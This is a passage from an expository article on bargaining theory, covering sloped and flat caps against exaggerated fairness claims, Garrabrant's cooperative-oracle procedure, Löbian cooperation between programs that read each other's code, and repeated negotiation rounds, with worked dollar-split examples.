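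X's penalty comes from Y's slope. If Y used a flat cap, X would get a whatever slope X had chosen for itself.

### How steep the slope has to be

Any positive slope makes exaggeration unprofitable against an opponent that uses a cap. But X may also meet parties that accept whatever X calls fair, which gives X a reason to claim more. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a single exploitable member of a population is enough to make everyone else skew their fair points if exaggeration loses them nothing against most of the others. When two exaggerators meet, they destroy most of the value. Under a flat cap, for example, two parties that each claim 90 cents end up with 10 cents each.

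With the formula above, it is possible to work out how many exploitable parties a given slope can withstand. Let p be the share of opponents that accept X's fair point as it stands. An extra cent in X's claim brings X a full cent from them. Against the rest, who make up 1 − p of the total, it costs X s/(1 − s) cents. X gains on average if

p > (1 − p) · s/(1 − s).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − s and cancelling ps leaves p > s. X therefore gains by exaggerating when the share of opponents that give in exceeds the slope. A slope of 0.1 is enough to deter X if fewer than one in ten opponents give in.

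A steeper slope protects against more of these opponents but increases the loss to honest parties who disagree. The following figures, calculated with the same formula, show this tradeoff. In the second and third columns, Y claims 50 cents and X claims 60. In the last column, both claim 60.

| Slope | X's payoff when only X claims 60 | Y's payoff when only X claims 60 | Each party's payoff when both claim 60 |
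|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| 0.1 | 48.9 cents | 38.9 cents | 37.8 cents |
| 0.25 | 46.7 cents | 36.7 cents | 33.3 cents |
| 0.5 | 40 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |

With the slope of one half from Yudkowsky's list, two parties who honestly differ by 20 cents about what is fair lose 60 cents between them. That loss is hard to justify unless exploitable opponents are common, and a party rarely knows how common they are.

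### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Sloped caps require outcomes between the fair points and no deal. There are none when X makes one offer that Y can only accept or reject. Y can still make an unfair offer unprofitable by accepting it only some of the time.

A comment under Yudkowsky's post applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. The first program treats (12, 12) as fair and accepts (11, 13) with a probability of 80 percent. The second program's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get at (12, 12). The first program's expected payoff is 10.4, which is better than the 8 it would get by always refusing.

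The second program is indifferent here, just as X is under a flat cap. Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, recommends accepting unfair splits with a probability low enough that the other side always does worse by offering them. Tom Shlomi gives an example in the comments. Suppose a fair deal would bring each trader $10, and one offers a deal worth $15 to itself and $4 to the other. The other trader accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, so the first expects slightly less than $10 and the second about $2.67.

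In the dollar example, under Shlomi's general rule, Y accepts X's fair point with a probability just below a/(1 − b). X averages just under a, almost the same as under a flat cap, but Y does worse. If a and b are both 0.4, Y accepts nearly two thirds of the time and averages about 27 cents, compared with 40 under the flat cap. Even if the parties toss a coin to decide who makes the offer, each averages only about 33 cents.

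Shlomi notes that two parties who both follow the rule can do better by choosing at random among X's proposal, Y's proposal and no deal. In the dollar example, the right probabilities are a for X's proposal, b for Y's, and 1 − a − b for no deal. X then expects a(1 − b) + ba, which is a, and Y expects b. This reproduces the flat cap without requiring an intermediate deal, and the parties can adjust the probabilities slightly to penalize exaggeration.

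Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the same discussion that a party needs to know the other side's payoff to calculate the right probability of accepting. If the trader in Shlomi's example passes off its $15 gain as $12, the other trader will accept about 83 percent of the time, and the first will average about $12.50. Shlomi agreed that the method is open to such lies, as bargaining solutions on the Pareto frontier generally are. He thought money is usually a reasonable estimate of each side's payoff when everything under negotiation has a price. Caps have the same weakness, because X can't limit Y's payoff without knowing what a deal is worth to Y.

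Another commenter, Dagon, asked why a party that can influence offers by refusing some of them should stop at its honest idea of fairness, when it could refuse anything below 80 percent and hope for better offers. Shlomi replied that an opponent who reasons similarly would do the same. In a split of $10, each would then allow the other only $2, and both would end up with $2. Dagon answered that many opponents don't reason that way. The rule doesn't settle this, since it takes a party's fair point as given and only protects that party from the other side's exaggeration.

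### Objections to the caps

Armstrong defended the flat cap by arguing that it gives both parties more than a sloped one. If neither party will let the other have more than it considers fair, (a, b) is the best they can do. With a and b both at 0.4, a slope of 0.1 reduces each party's payoff from 40 cents to 37.8 cents.

A party also has a reason to flatten its own cap. If X switches to a flat cap while Y keeps a slope of 0.1, X's payoff rises from 37.8 cents to 38 and Y's rises to 40. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post extended this reasoning to the limit where both slopes shrink toward zero and each party gets almost exactly what the other considers fair. But this reasoning assumes the claims are fixed. If X chooses its claim after learning how steep Y's cap is, Y's slope can discourage X from exaggerating.

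Critics of the flat cap replied that X's indifference makes Y's payoff depend on X's goodwill. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximize their own payoff and, when two options are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. Under a flat cap, a pirate would leave Y with nothing, because it can set b to zero without losing a cent. Even a tiny slope prevents this. The commenter also mentioned petty sadists, who would give up a little of their own payoff to hurt the other side. With a slope of s, X loses s cents for each cent that Y loses, so the slope deters only those who would give up less than that. Small mistakes can also tip an indifferent party either way.

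The same commenter compared penalties to training wheels. Highly capable parties that can fully inspect each other's way of deciding would need smaller and smaller penalties, and would end up close to the flat cap. Parties with less reason to trust each other need larger penalties.

Fair points can also serve as threats. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and X tells Y to raise a to 0.6 or X will lower b to 0.1. If Y gives in and X moves b to 0.4, X gets 60 cents and Y gets 40. If Y refuses and X carries out the threat under a flat cap, X still gets 50 cents and Y gets 10. Carrying out the threat costs X nothing, which makes it believable. With a slope of 0.1, carrying it out would cost X 4.4 cents, but it would leave Y with less than 6 cents instead of 10.

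One commenter on the post replied that every system is open to threats of this kind. Even if a coin toss gives one party complete control of the outcome, each party can threaten beforehand to be a harsh dictator unless the other promises to be a kind one. Yudkowsky's refusal to give in to blackmail would remove the incentive, because X gains nothing from the threat if X knows that Y will keep a at 0.5 regardless. Another commenter concluded that the flat cap seems best for parties that can reliably commit to such a refusal.

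*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that the descending lists work well once both parties have adopted them, but that both may well not. In its example, one AI system is confident that a second will back down to avoid a damaging fight. If the first agrees to use the lists, the second no longer has to fear the fight and may claim more, so the first refuses. The second could promise not to claim more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first had refused, which is hard to verify.

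The dollar example shows why a milder penalty for incompatible claims can encourage larger ones. Suppose 5 percent of opponents accept anything and the rest insist on an even split. In Nash's demand game, X averages 3 cents if it claims 60, since it gets nothing from the 95 percent who insist on half. Under a flat cap, the same claim averages 50.5 cents, slightly more than the 50 X would get by being honest. A slope of 0.1 lowers the average to 49.4 cents, so X no longer gains by exaggerating, though the margin is small.

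The essay also questions the assumption that others will adapt to a party's policy. A party that refuses to adjust its fair point to others' demands, so as not to be exploited, can't be sure that they will adjust theirs, because they may have committed themselves for the same reason.

### Garrabrant's general version

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) worked with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon to formalize Yudkowsky's idea for programs that can reason about one another's behaviour. Their approach lets each player specify separately what it considers fair to itself, and it applies to any number of players.

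*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, the second post in the series, describes the procedure. Each player i has a finite list of actions and chooses a probability for each. An outcome r consists of all the players' choices, and r<sub>i</sub> is player i's part of it. Player i also has a payoff function U<sub>i</sub>, which varies continuously with r, and a fair set F<sub>i</sub>, which contains every outcome in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which player i exploits others. The players pick an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every fair set, meaning that none of the others is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.

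The procedure fails if the fair sets have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts the sets that players may use. A player controls only its own actions. It must therefore have some way to avoid feeling exploited whatever the others do. Let f<sub>i</sub>(r) be the set of choices that player i would find acceptable in response to the outcome r. This set must meet three conditions:

- It always contains at least one choice.
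- If it contains two choices, it also contains every mixture of them.
- If a series of outcomes approaches r, and acceptable responses to those outcomes approach some choice, that choice is an acceptable response to r.

The fair set F<sub>i</sub> then consists of the outcomes in which player i's choice r<sub>i</sub> is one of the acceptable choices in f<sub>i</sub>(r). The last two conditions prevent sudden jumps. For example, a player might want to cooperate for certain with anyone whose probability of cooperating is exactly 1, and never with anyone whose probability is lower. It may do so only if it also accepts cooperating with any probability between 0 and 1 as a response to a probability of exactly 1.

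Mathematicians call functions with these properties Kakutani maps. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point, here an outcome that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. The theorem applies because the possible outcomes form a closed, bounded set that includes all mixtures. Garrabrant uses the theorem as follows to prove that the procedure always has an answer.

1. Combine the players' maps into a single map f, which assigns to each outcome r every combination of choices that the players find acceptable in response to r. This combined map also meets the three conditions.
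2. By Kakutani's theorem, f has at least one fixed point. At a fixed point, every player's choice is acceptable to that player, so the fixed points are exactly the outcomes that belong to all the fair sets. Call this set F. It is not empty, and it is closed and bounded.
3. A continuous function reaches a maximum on any such set. Keep only the outcomes in F that are best for player 1. Among those, keep the ones that are best for player 2, and continue through the last player. At least one outcome remains.
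4. An outcome that remains is Pareto optimal in F. Suppose another outcome in F were at least as good for everyone. It could only tie for player 1, because nothing in F is better for player 1, so it would survive the first cut. It could then only tie for player 2, and so on. It therefore can't be better for anyone.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. In the first example, each player feels exploited if the other gets more than it does. The first player's fair set is p ≤ q, which it can guarantee by cooperating no more often than the other. The second player's is q ≤ p. The two sets overlap only where p = q. The best of these outcomes is p = q = 1, where both cooperate for certain and each gets 1.

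In the second example, each player thinks that it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims a payoff of 1.1 and would leave the other 0.8. Both use a sloped cap with s = 0.1, so for every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it lowers the other's maximum by 0.1. The first player accepts an outcome if

0.8 − U<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U<sub>1</sub>).

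Replacing the payoffs with 2q − p and 2p − q and collecting terms gives 2.1p ≤ 1.2q + 0.69, which is the same as

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

The second player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. On a graph, the outcomes that both accept form a kite. The best point for both players is where both conditions hold with equality and p equals q. Then 70p = 40p + 23, so p = q = 23/30. Each player cooperates about 77 percent of the time and gets about 0.77. If each player instead capped the other's payoff at a flat 0.8, both would cooperate 80 percent of the time and get 0.8 each. If they agreed about fairness, they would get 1 each.

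A player can't use a slope s so steep that no response satisfies it. Against an opponent that never cooperates, the first player can at most defect too, which leaves both with zero. At a payoff of zero, it caps the other player's payoff at 0.8 − 1.1s. If s is above about 0.73, this cap is negative and the player can't enforce it, so the rule no longer defines a valid fair set.

Garrabrant regards how a player should define what is fair to it as a wide-open question. Choosing among Pareto optimal outcomes is also difficult. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* adds a third player to the first example, with no actions of its own and a payoff equal to minus the sum of the other two. Any gain for the first two players is now a loss for the third, so every outcome with p = q is Pareto optimal, including the one in which both defect. Garrabrant's solution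 is to ignore the preferences of players whose behaviour the first two don't take into account. Even with two players, several outcomes can be Pareto optimal, as when one player always cooperates, and the procedure then picks one of these outcomes arbitrarily.

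## Why overlapping acceptable regions can end in no deal

Yudkowsky designed the caps in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* to stop a party from gaining by claiming too much, but they work less well when both parties claim too little.

Let a and b both be 0.6 again. The parties can't settle at (a, b), because that would take $1.20. The caps instead allow any point on the frontier where X gets between 40 and 60 cents.

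A party's acceptable region is the set of feasible outcomes it would accept. Two regions overlap when they share several points of the frontier. When claims conflict, (a, b) is the best deal for both parties, but on a shared stretch of the frontier, each cent X gains comes from Y, and the caps don't determine where to stop. Sloping the caps doesn't help, because X's sloped cap still meets the frontier at X's fair point.

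Two people in this position would probably split the difference, but computer programs need instructions for what to try and in what order. Researchers ran into the problem when they tried to build the flat cap into programs that can read each other's code.

### How programs can cooperate by reading each other's code

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, players who can't see each other's plans each do better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a version, first studied by Tennenholtz in 2004, in which each player sends a program that can read the opposing program's code before the game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by sending a different one.

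If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two copies will cooperate and get 2 each. But if someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two no longer match and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

Running the other program to see what it does is no better. As *Intuitive cooperation* explains, if Bob's program also runs its opponent, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither reaches an answer.

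*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use proofs, so they can cooperate without being identical. They never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots avoid getting stuck in this way, even though each seems to be waiting for proof about the other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any sufficiently strong system of axioms and any statement C. If the system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", then it can prove C. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, describes its subject as the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats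 its own output as part of the world.

For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose a proof of C exists. Then each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate. So C is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' code, so the system of axioms can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
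4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.
5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Researchers call this Löbian cooperation. A FairBot cooperates only if it has proof that the other program will too, so it doesn't need to rely on trust. The argument above lets the programs search for as long as they need, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs with limited searches. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have since checked Löbian cooperation in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They also automated writing cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

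The same method works for deals other than mutual cooperation. X's program can search for a proof that Y's program will carry out its part of some deal. If it finds one, it carries out X's part, and otherwise it does what it would have done without a deal. Two such programs can reach any deal that both parties prefer to the disagreement point, provided that they look for the same one. Reading each other's code removes the risk of betrayal, so the only remaining problem is agreeing on which deal to look for. If X's program looks only for (0.6, 0.4) and Y's only for (0.4, 0.6), both searches fail and both parties get nothing.

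### Why the programs need a shared list

A program that can accept several deals has to search for them one at a time. Suppose Y's program searches for its second deal only after its search for the first has failed. To prove that Y's program will take the second deal, X's program must then prove that the first search fails.

A single system of axioms can't prove that a search for a proof within it will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so every search in it would succeed. Proving that even one search fails would therefore prove the system consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

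The programs get around this by using stronger axioms at each step. They start from Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each level can prove that searches at lower levels failed, so the programs look for a proof about the first deal on a list at level 1, the second at level 2 and the Nth at level N. Each program skips any deal that is unacceptable to it. Both can find a proof about the same deal only if they reach it at the same level.

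They also need a finite list of candidate deals. The feasible set contains infinitely many points, so the designer draws a grid through it, with lines at the payoffs that the parties' basic options give them on the frontier. The candidates are the feasible points where grid lines cross.

In the dollar example, suppose the lines are at 40, 50 and 60 cents for each party. Leaving aside deals in which someone gets nothing, there are six candidates:

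- (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), which are on the frontier;
- (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), which waste 10 cents;
- (0.4, 0.4), which wastes 20.

The number of grid lines between a point and (0, 0), including those through the point, measures how far out the point is. The count is four for the points on the frontier, three for the next two and two for (0.4, 0.4). The shared list has to run from the highest count to the lowest. Points with equal counts can come in any order, as long as both programs use the same order.

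With rival claims, this reproduces the flat cap. If a and b are both 0.4, X's program accepts only the deals that give Y 40 cents, and Y's accepts only those that give X 40 cents. The only candidate both accept is (0.4, 0.4), which is last on the list, and the programs find it at level 6. The same happens on any grid that includes (a, b). That point is at least as good for both parties as any other they both accept, so it is farther out and comes earlier on the list. The order of points with equal counts doesn't affect the result.

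The method also works for more than two parties. Each party accepts an outcome only if nobody else gets more than its fair point gives them, so each party's payoff is capped at the smallest amount that any other party's fair point gives it. If three people dividing a dollar each claim 40 cents and would leave the others 30 cents each, they get 30 cents each and waste 10. But if each claims 20 cents and would leave the others 40 cents each, the caps again allow many ways to divide the whole dollar.

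### What happens when the lists are in opposite orders

With a and b both at 0.6, both programs accept all six candidates on the grid. They settle on whichever comes first on the list, so the order now decides who gets 60 cents and who gets 40. X does best if the list starts with (0.6, 0.4), and Y does best if it starts with (0.4, 0.6).

Suppose each party writes its own list with its favourite deal first, and these two deals are the only candidates.

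| Proof level | X's program looks for | Y's program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) |

At level 1, X's program needs a proof that Y's program will settle on (0.6, 0.4). Y's program would do so only after its own level 1 search had failed, and PA+1 can't prove that a search in PA+1 fails. X's search therefore fails, and so does Y's. At level 2, X's program would accept (0.4, 0.6) and looks for a proof that Y's program will too. But Y's program would have accepted that deal only at level 1, which it has already passed. Neither program has another deal to try, so both fall back on the disagreement point and each party gets nothing, although each would have accepted either deal.

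Adding an even split changes the result. If X's list is (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and Y's is the reverse, both programs look for (0.5, 0.5) at level 2 and agree on it. With four deals in reverse order, the programs look for different deals at every level and never agree, while with five they agree at level 3. Two parties with completely opposed lists reach a deal only if the number of candidates is odd, which has nothing to do with fairness or with what either party wants.

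A party that knows the other's list can get more than an even split. Suppose Y's list is (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4). X can put the even split first, Y's favourite second and its own favourite third. The lists then differ at levels 1 and 2 and match at level 3, where X gets 60 cents. Y can do the same to X. If each expects the other to lead with its favourite deal and uses this strategy, both lists start with the even split and the programs agree on it at level 1. A party therefore can't choose a good list without guessing what the other's will be.

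Choosing the order at random would be fairer but still unreliable. Two randomly shuffled lists have no match at any level half the time when there are two deals, a third of the time when there are three, and about 37 percent of the time when there are many.

The parties could try to agree on an order before they look for a deal. Each program could draw repeatedly from a collection of orders that seem natural to it and check at each proof level whether the other has drawn the same one. If each collection has four orders and one is in both, the programs match in one draw out of 16 on average, and after 50 draws they would still have no agreed order about 4 percent of the time. This suits parties that don't mind which order they use. But when their acceptable regions overlap, each party would prefer a collection of orders that favour itself, and the two collections might then have no order in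 common.

Shared dice don't entirely solve the problem either. The parties already need a shared source of randomness, since the feasible set includes gambles. But they would also have to agree on which roll stands for which order, and a party that cares about the order will care about that assignment too.

### Why someone always gains by claiming more

Suppose an outsider imposes a single list, so that the programs are certain to meet, and the list begins with (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4). If a and b are both 0.6, the parties settle on the first deal and X gets 40 cents. If X lowers b to 0.5, its program skips the first deal and they settle on the second. If X lowers b to 0.4, its program skips the second as well and X gets 60 cents. But if Y, fearing that X will do this, lowers a to 0.4 at the same time, the programs find no deal that both accept until they reach (0.4, 0.4).

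A different list would not remove the incentive, and neither would any other rule that takes the parties' fair points and carries out an outcome whenever both name it. Under such a rule, X can get a by naming Y's fair point as its own, and Y can get b by naming X's. Neither gains by doing this only if X already gets at least a and Y at least b. When a + b is above 1, those payoffs add up to more than a dollar, so at least one party gains by claiming more.

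With rival claims the same argument causes no trouble, because a + b is below 1 and so (a, b) is feasible. This is why the flat cap can make exaggeration pointless for rival claims but has no counterpart for generous parties. A repair can still reduce the chance of a breakdown, the money wasted or the reward for exaggeration.

### Accepting nothing better than one's own fair point

Jessica Taylor proposed that a party accept an outcome only if it gives no one, including that party, more than they would get at the accepting party's fair point. X then accepts at most 1 − b for itself and b for Y, while Y accepts at most a for X and 1 − a for itself. The best outcome that meets all four limits gives each party the smaller of its payoffs at the two fair points.

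With rival claims, that is the same point as under flat caps. With generous claims, it is (1 − b, 1 − a). Because it is always a single point, the parties no longer need to agree on how to order the frontier, and they can't end up at different points on it. But they waste whatever neither claims. With a and b both at 0.6, each gets 40 cents and the remaining 20 cents go to nobody. If each offers the other the whole dollar, neither gets anything.

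X's payoff is 1 − b as long as the claims total less than a dollar, so each extra cent it claims raises its payoff by a cent. The payoffs below assume that Y keeps a at 0.6 and so claims 40 cents.

| X claims | X gets | Y gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | 40 cents | nothing |
| 80 cents | 60 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
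| $1 | 60 cents | nothing | 40 cents |

Up to 60 cents, X's gain costs Y nothing. It only recovers money that would have been wasted, so it is hard to call it exploitation. But if both parties raise their claims from 40 to 60 cents at once, each still gets 40 cents and 20 cents are still lost, this time because the claims conflict.

If X doesn't know a, it has a stronger reason to exaggerate. Claiming more never lowers its payoff, whatever a turns out to be, and raises it if Y is generous. X can therefore always safely claim the whole dollar, and so can Y, but if both do, they get nothing. If Y's cap sloped slightly, overclaiming would lower X's payoff, and X would do best to claim exactly what Y leaves it. X would have to guess that amount, as in Nash's demand game, but a wrong guess would usually cost it less.

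### Searching through a list of products

Another proposal drops the grid to avoid wasting money when the parties are generous. Each program states only the payoff it will take, and both get zero if the two payoffs aren't feasible together. The programs share a list of numbers, running from a large one down to zero, instead of an ordered list of deals. Each number is a possible product of the two payoffs, x · y. For each number, a program finds the point on the edge of its own cap where the payoffs have that product.

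In a small example of the search, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2). X considers (3, 2) fair and Y considers (2, 3) fair, so flat caps would lead to (2, 2). The shared products are 6, 4 and 0. For X, a product of 6 stands for (3, 2), and for Y it stands for (2, 3). A product of 4 stands for (2, 2) for both.

The programs first check whether both can get more than their fair claims. At levels 1 to 3, each program tries three times its own fair claim, then one and a half times, then the claim itself. X's fair claim is 3, so it tries 9 and then 4.5, neither of which is possible. It then tries 3, which would require a proof that Y will take only 2, and it doesn't find one.

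From level 4 on, the programs try the products in descending order. For a product of 6, X again asks for 3, and the proof search fails like the last one. At level 5, for a product of 4, X's program will take 2 if it can prove that Y's will take no more than 2, and Y's program searches for the matching proof about X's. The two proofs depend on each other, but by Löb's theorem both programs find them, and the result is (2, 2).

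Generous parties settle during the opening stage. In the dollar example with a and b both at 0.6, each party claims 40 cents. If the list has ten products, the programs try 10 times their claims, then 10/2 times, 10/3 times and so on. The largest of these multiples that both can have is 10/8, or 1.25, which gives them 50 cents each at the eighth attempt. With a long enough list, the parties divide the whole dollar in proportion to their claims, as under the proportional version of the demand game. Changing the unit of either party's payoffs doesn't affect the result, as long as the products change with it. But two people who each offer the other the whole dollar still get nothing, because their claims are zero and multiplying them doesn't change that.

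X still gains by exaggerating. If it raises its claim from 40 to 60 cents while Y keeps claiming 40, its payoff rises from 50 to 60 cents. This 10-cent gain is half of what X could gain under the componentwise minimum, but here all of it comes from Y.

The parties have to agree on the products in advance. If these are evenly spaced, the parties need to agree only on the largest product and how many there are. Some participants in the discussion wondered why the programs shouldn't announce their acceptable regions as well. The procedure would then be very short. Each program would find the deal with the largest product among those that everyone accepts, and take its share if it could prove that the outcome would be acceptable to it.

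With a and b both at 0.6, this simpler version gives an even split. It still rewards exaggeration, because if X raises its claim to 60 cents, the only full division left is (0.6, 0.4).

The reply to the suggestion was that programs can settle only some things without communicating. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and have never exchanged a message. Programs might similarly converge on a list of evenly spaced products because it is an obvious choice, but they couldn't infer the exact shape of an unfamiliar program's acceptable region from their surroundings.

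### Drawing candidate deals at random

Random sampling needs even less advance agreement. Each program draws a long sequence of deals from its own acceptable region, with a strong bias toward deals that pay it well, and looks for its Nth draw at proof level N. The probability that X's program draws a given deal is proportional to e^(Kx), where x is X's payoff and K sets the strength of the bias. Y's program does the same with its own payoff y. The chance that both draw the same deal at the same level is then proportional to

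e^(K<sub>X</sub>x + K<sub>Y</sub>y).

With rival claims, no deal that both parties accept gives either of them more than (a, b) does, so that point has the highest chance of a match. If the biases are strong and the sequences are long enough, the programs will very probably settle close to it. The programs must draw from the same finite set of candidates, though they don't need a shared order. A looser version removes the need for a shared set by having X's program look for a proof that its choice will yield at least its target payoff. The logic also requires an extra technical assumption for a match to guarantee a deal.

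Overlap gives a worse result. On the frontier, x + y always equals one dollar, so if both biases are equally strong, every point in the overlap is equally likely. X can make the points it prefers more likely by strengthening its own bias.

Suppose again that the only candidates are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), that the programs make 50 draws, and that the first match becomes the deal. If each program draws its favourite 90 percent of the time, they almost always reach a deal, and the two deals are equally likely. If X raises its rate to 99 percent while Y stays at 90, X gets its favourite in 92 percent of the deals, and its average share of a deal rises from 50 cents to 58. Y has the same incentive. If both use 99 percent, they match in about 2 percent of draws and end up with nothing 37 percent of the time.

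In this example, X has only become slower to look at the deals that favour Y, which is another way of bargaining hard. It hasn't changed its fair point or rejected any deal.

### When the procedure picks for the players

Garrabrant's procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* can't fail this way, because it selects an outcome for the players instead of making them find one. His third example shows how much that selection can matter. Two players play the same prisoner's dilemma as before, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The first considers itself exploited if it cooperates more often than the second. The second always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it does so.

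Both players accept every outcome in which the second player is certain to cooperate, whatever the first does. If the first cooperates with probability p, the first gets 2 − p and the second gets 2p − 1. Raising p helps the second player and hurts the first, so all these outcomes are Pareto optimal. At p = 1, each player gets 1. At p = 0, the first gets 2 and the second gets −1, which is less than the 0 it would get if both defected.

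Garrabrant leaves the choice among these outcomes open. The second player could secure a payoff of 1 by adopting the first player's standard and refusing to cooperate more often than its opponent does, so its generosity may reduce its payoff by as much as 2. If the two had to choose an outcome through their own ordered lists, the first would start with p = 0 and the second, if it cared about its payoff, with p = 1. One commenter suggested that they instead keep applying their ideas of fairness to the remaining outcomes until the set stops changing.

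## Repeating the negotiation until nothing changes

When the parties settle on the componentwise minimum of their fair points, part of the dollar often goes to nobody. With a and b both at 0.6, Jessica Taylor's rule gives each party 40 cents and wastes 20. A participant in the online discussion of her rule suggested using such a result as the starting point for another round. If the parties agree on some outcome N, they don't carry it out yet. They negotiate again, considering only outcomes that each finds at least as good as N, and repeat this until a round changes nothing.

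For any given claims, the extra rounds can only help, because both parties can always fall back on N. But the extra rounds also change which claims are worth making.

### How the rounds work

The suggestion left open how a single round should end. If each round ends at the componentwise minimum, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the disagreement point (0, 0).
2. Each party names a fair point on the part of the Pareto frontier where both do at least as well as at the current disagreement point.
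3. Take the componentwise minimum of the two fair points.
4. If this is the same as the current disagreement point, stop and carry it out. Otherwise, make it the new disagreement point and return to step 2.

A result that another round would leave unchanged is a fixed point.

The procedure's result depends on what the parties claim in later rounds. The simplest assumption is that they keep making the same proportional concessions. In every round, Y's fair point gives X a fraction a of the money still undivided, and X's fair point gives Y a fraction b of it.

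Suppose a and b are both 0.4. The first round gives each party 40 cents, and 20 cents remain. In the second round each party claims 12 of those 20 cents and leaves 8 to the other, so each gains 8. That leaves 4 cents, and the third round gives each party another 1.6. They now have 49.6 cents each, with less than a cent undivided.

If a and b are both 0.6, the payoffs in every round are the same as in the previous case, but the reason is different. Each party claims only 8 of the 20 cents in the second round and gets what it claims. In both cases the payoffs approach 50 cents each, so repeating the negotiation recovers almost all the money that a single round wastes. The payoffs never reach 50 cents, so in practice the parties would stop once the remainder was too small to matter.

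### When the parties don't change their minds

The rounds may recover nothing if the parties hold fixed views about the whole dollar. Suppose X believes its work entitles it to 60 cents, and Y believes the same about its own. After the first round, each has 40 cents. X still thinks (0.6, 0.4) is fair, and that outcome is still available, so X names it again. Y again names (0.4, 0.6). The componentwise minimum is still (0.4, 0.4), so the procedure stops with 20 cents wasted. Two generous parties who keep naming their original fair points stop at the same place.

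Extra rounds help parties whose idea of fairness depends on what each would get without a deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both depend on this. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) uses an example in which these two solutions are as far apart as they can be when each party's best payoff is 1. The feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). The Nash solution is (0.5, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67).

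Suppose X sincerely favours Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and Y sincerely favours Nash's. The first round ends at (0.5, 0.67). The outcomes that are better for both parties than this one form a triangle, and on a triangle the two solutions coincide. Both parties therefore name (0.58, 0.83) in the second round, and the negotiation ends on the frontier, with both better off than after the first round and neither having given up its principle.

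X could have done better by exaggerating in the first round only. If X had claimed (1, 0), that round would have ended at (0.5, 0). Even if X had then returned to its sincere principle, both solutions would have yielded (0.75, 0.5) in the second round, giving X 0.75 instead of 0.58.

Economists have studied other ways of repeating a negotiation between parties with different principles. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) briefly mentions van Damme's version, in which the rounds converge to the Nash solution under certain conditions.

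### Why exaggeration pays when rounds are free

The participants in the discussion gave no formula for how much X gains by exaggerating in the dollar example, but adding up the rounds gives an exact one, assuming constant proportional concessions.

When claims conflict, each round gives X a fraction a of what remains and gives Y a fraction b. Their gains are always in the ratio a to b, and with unlimited rounds the whole dollar is eventually divided between them. X therefore gets

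a/(a + b).

When both parties are generous, each gets its own claim in every round. X's gains are to Y's as 1 − b is to 1 − a, so X gets

(1 − b)/(2 − a − b).

Both expressions rise as b falls. The table shows X's payoff when Y keeps a at 0.4. In the third column, gains lose half their value with each round of delay.

| b | X after one round | X if later gains lose half their value each round | X after unlimited free rounds | Y after unlimited free rounds |
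|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 cents | 44 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.2 | 40 cents | 50 cents | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| 0.1 | 40 cents | 53 cents | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| 0 | 40 cents | 57 cents | $1 | nothing |

In a single round, X is indifferent to lowering b, because doing so only increases the amount wasted. With more rounds, the money wasted in the first round becomes the money to be divided in the second, and X takes a share of that too.

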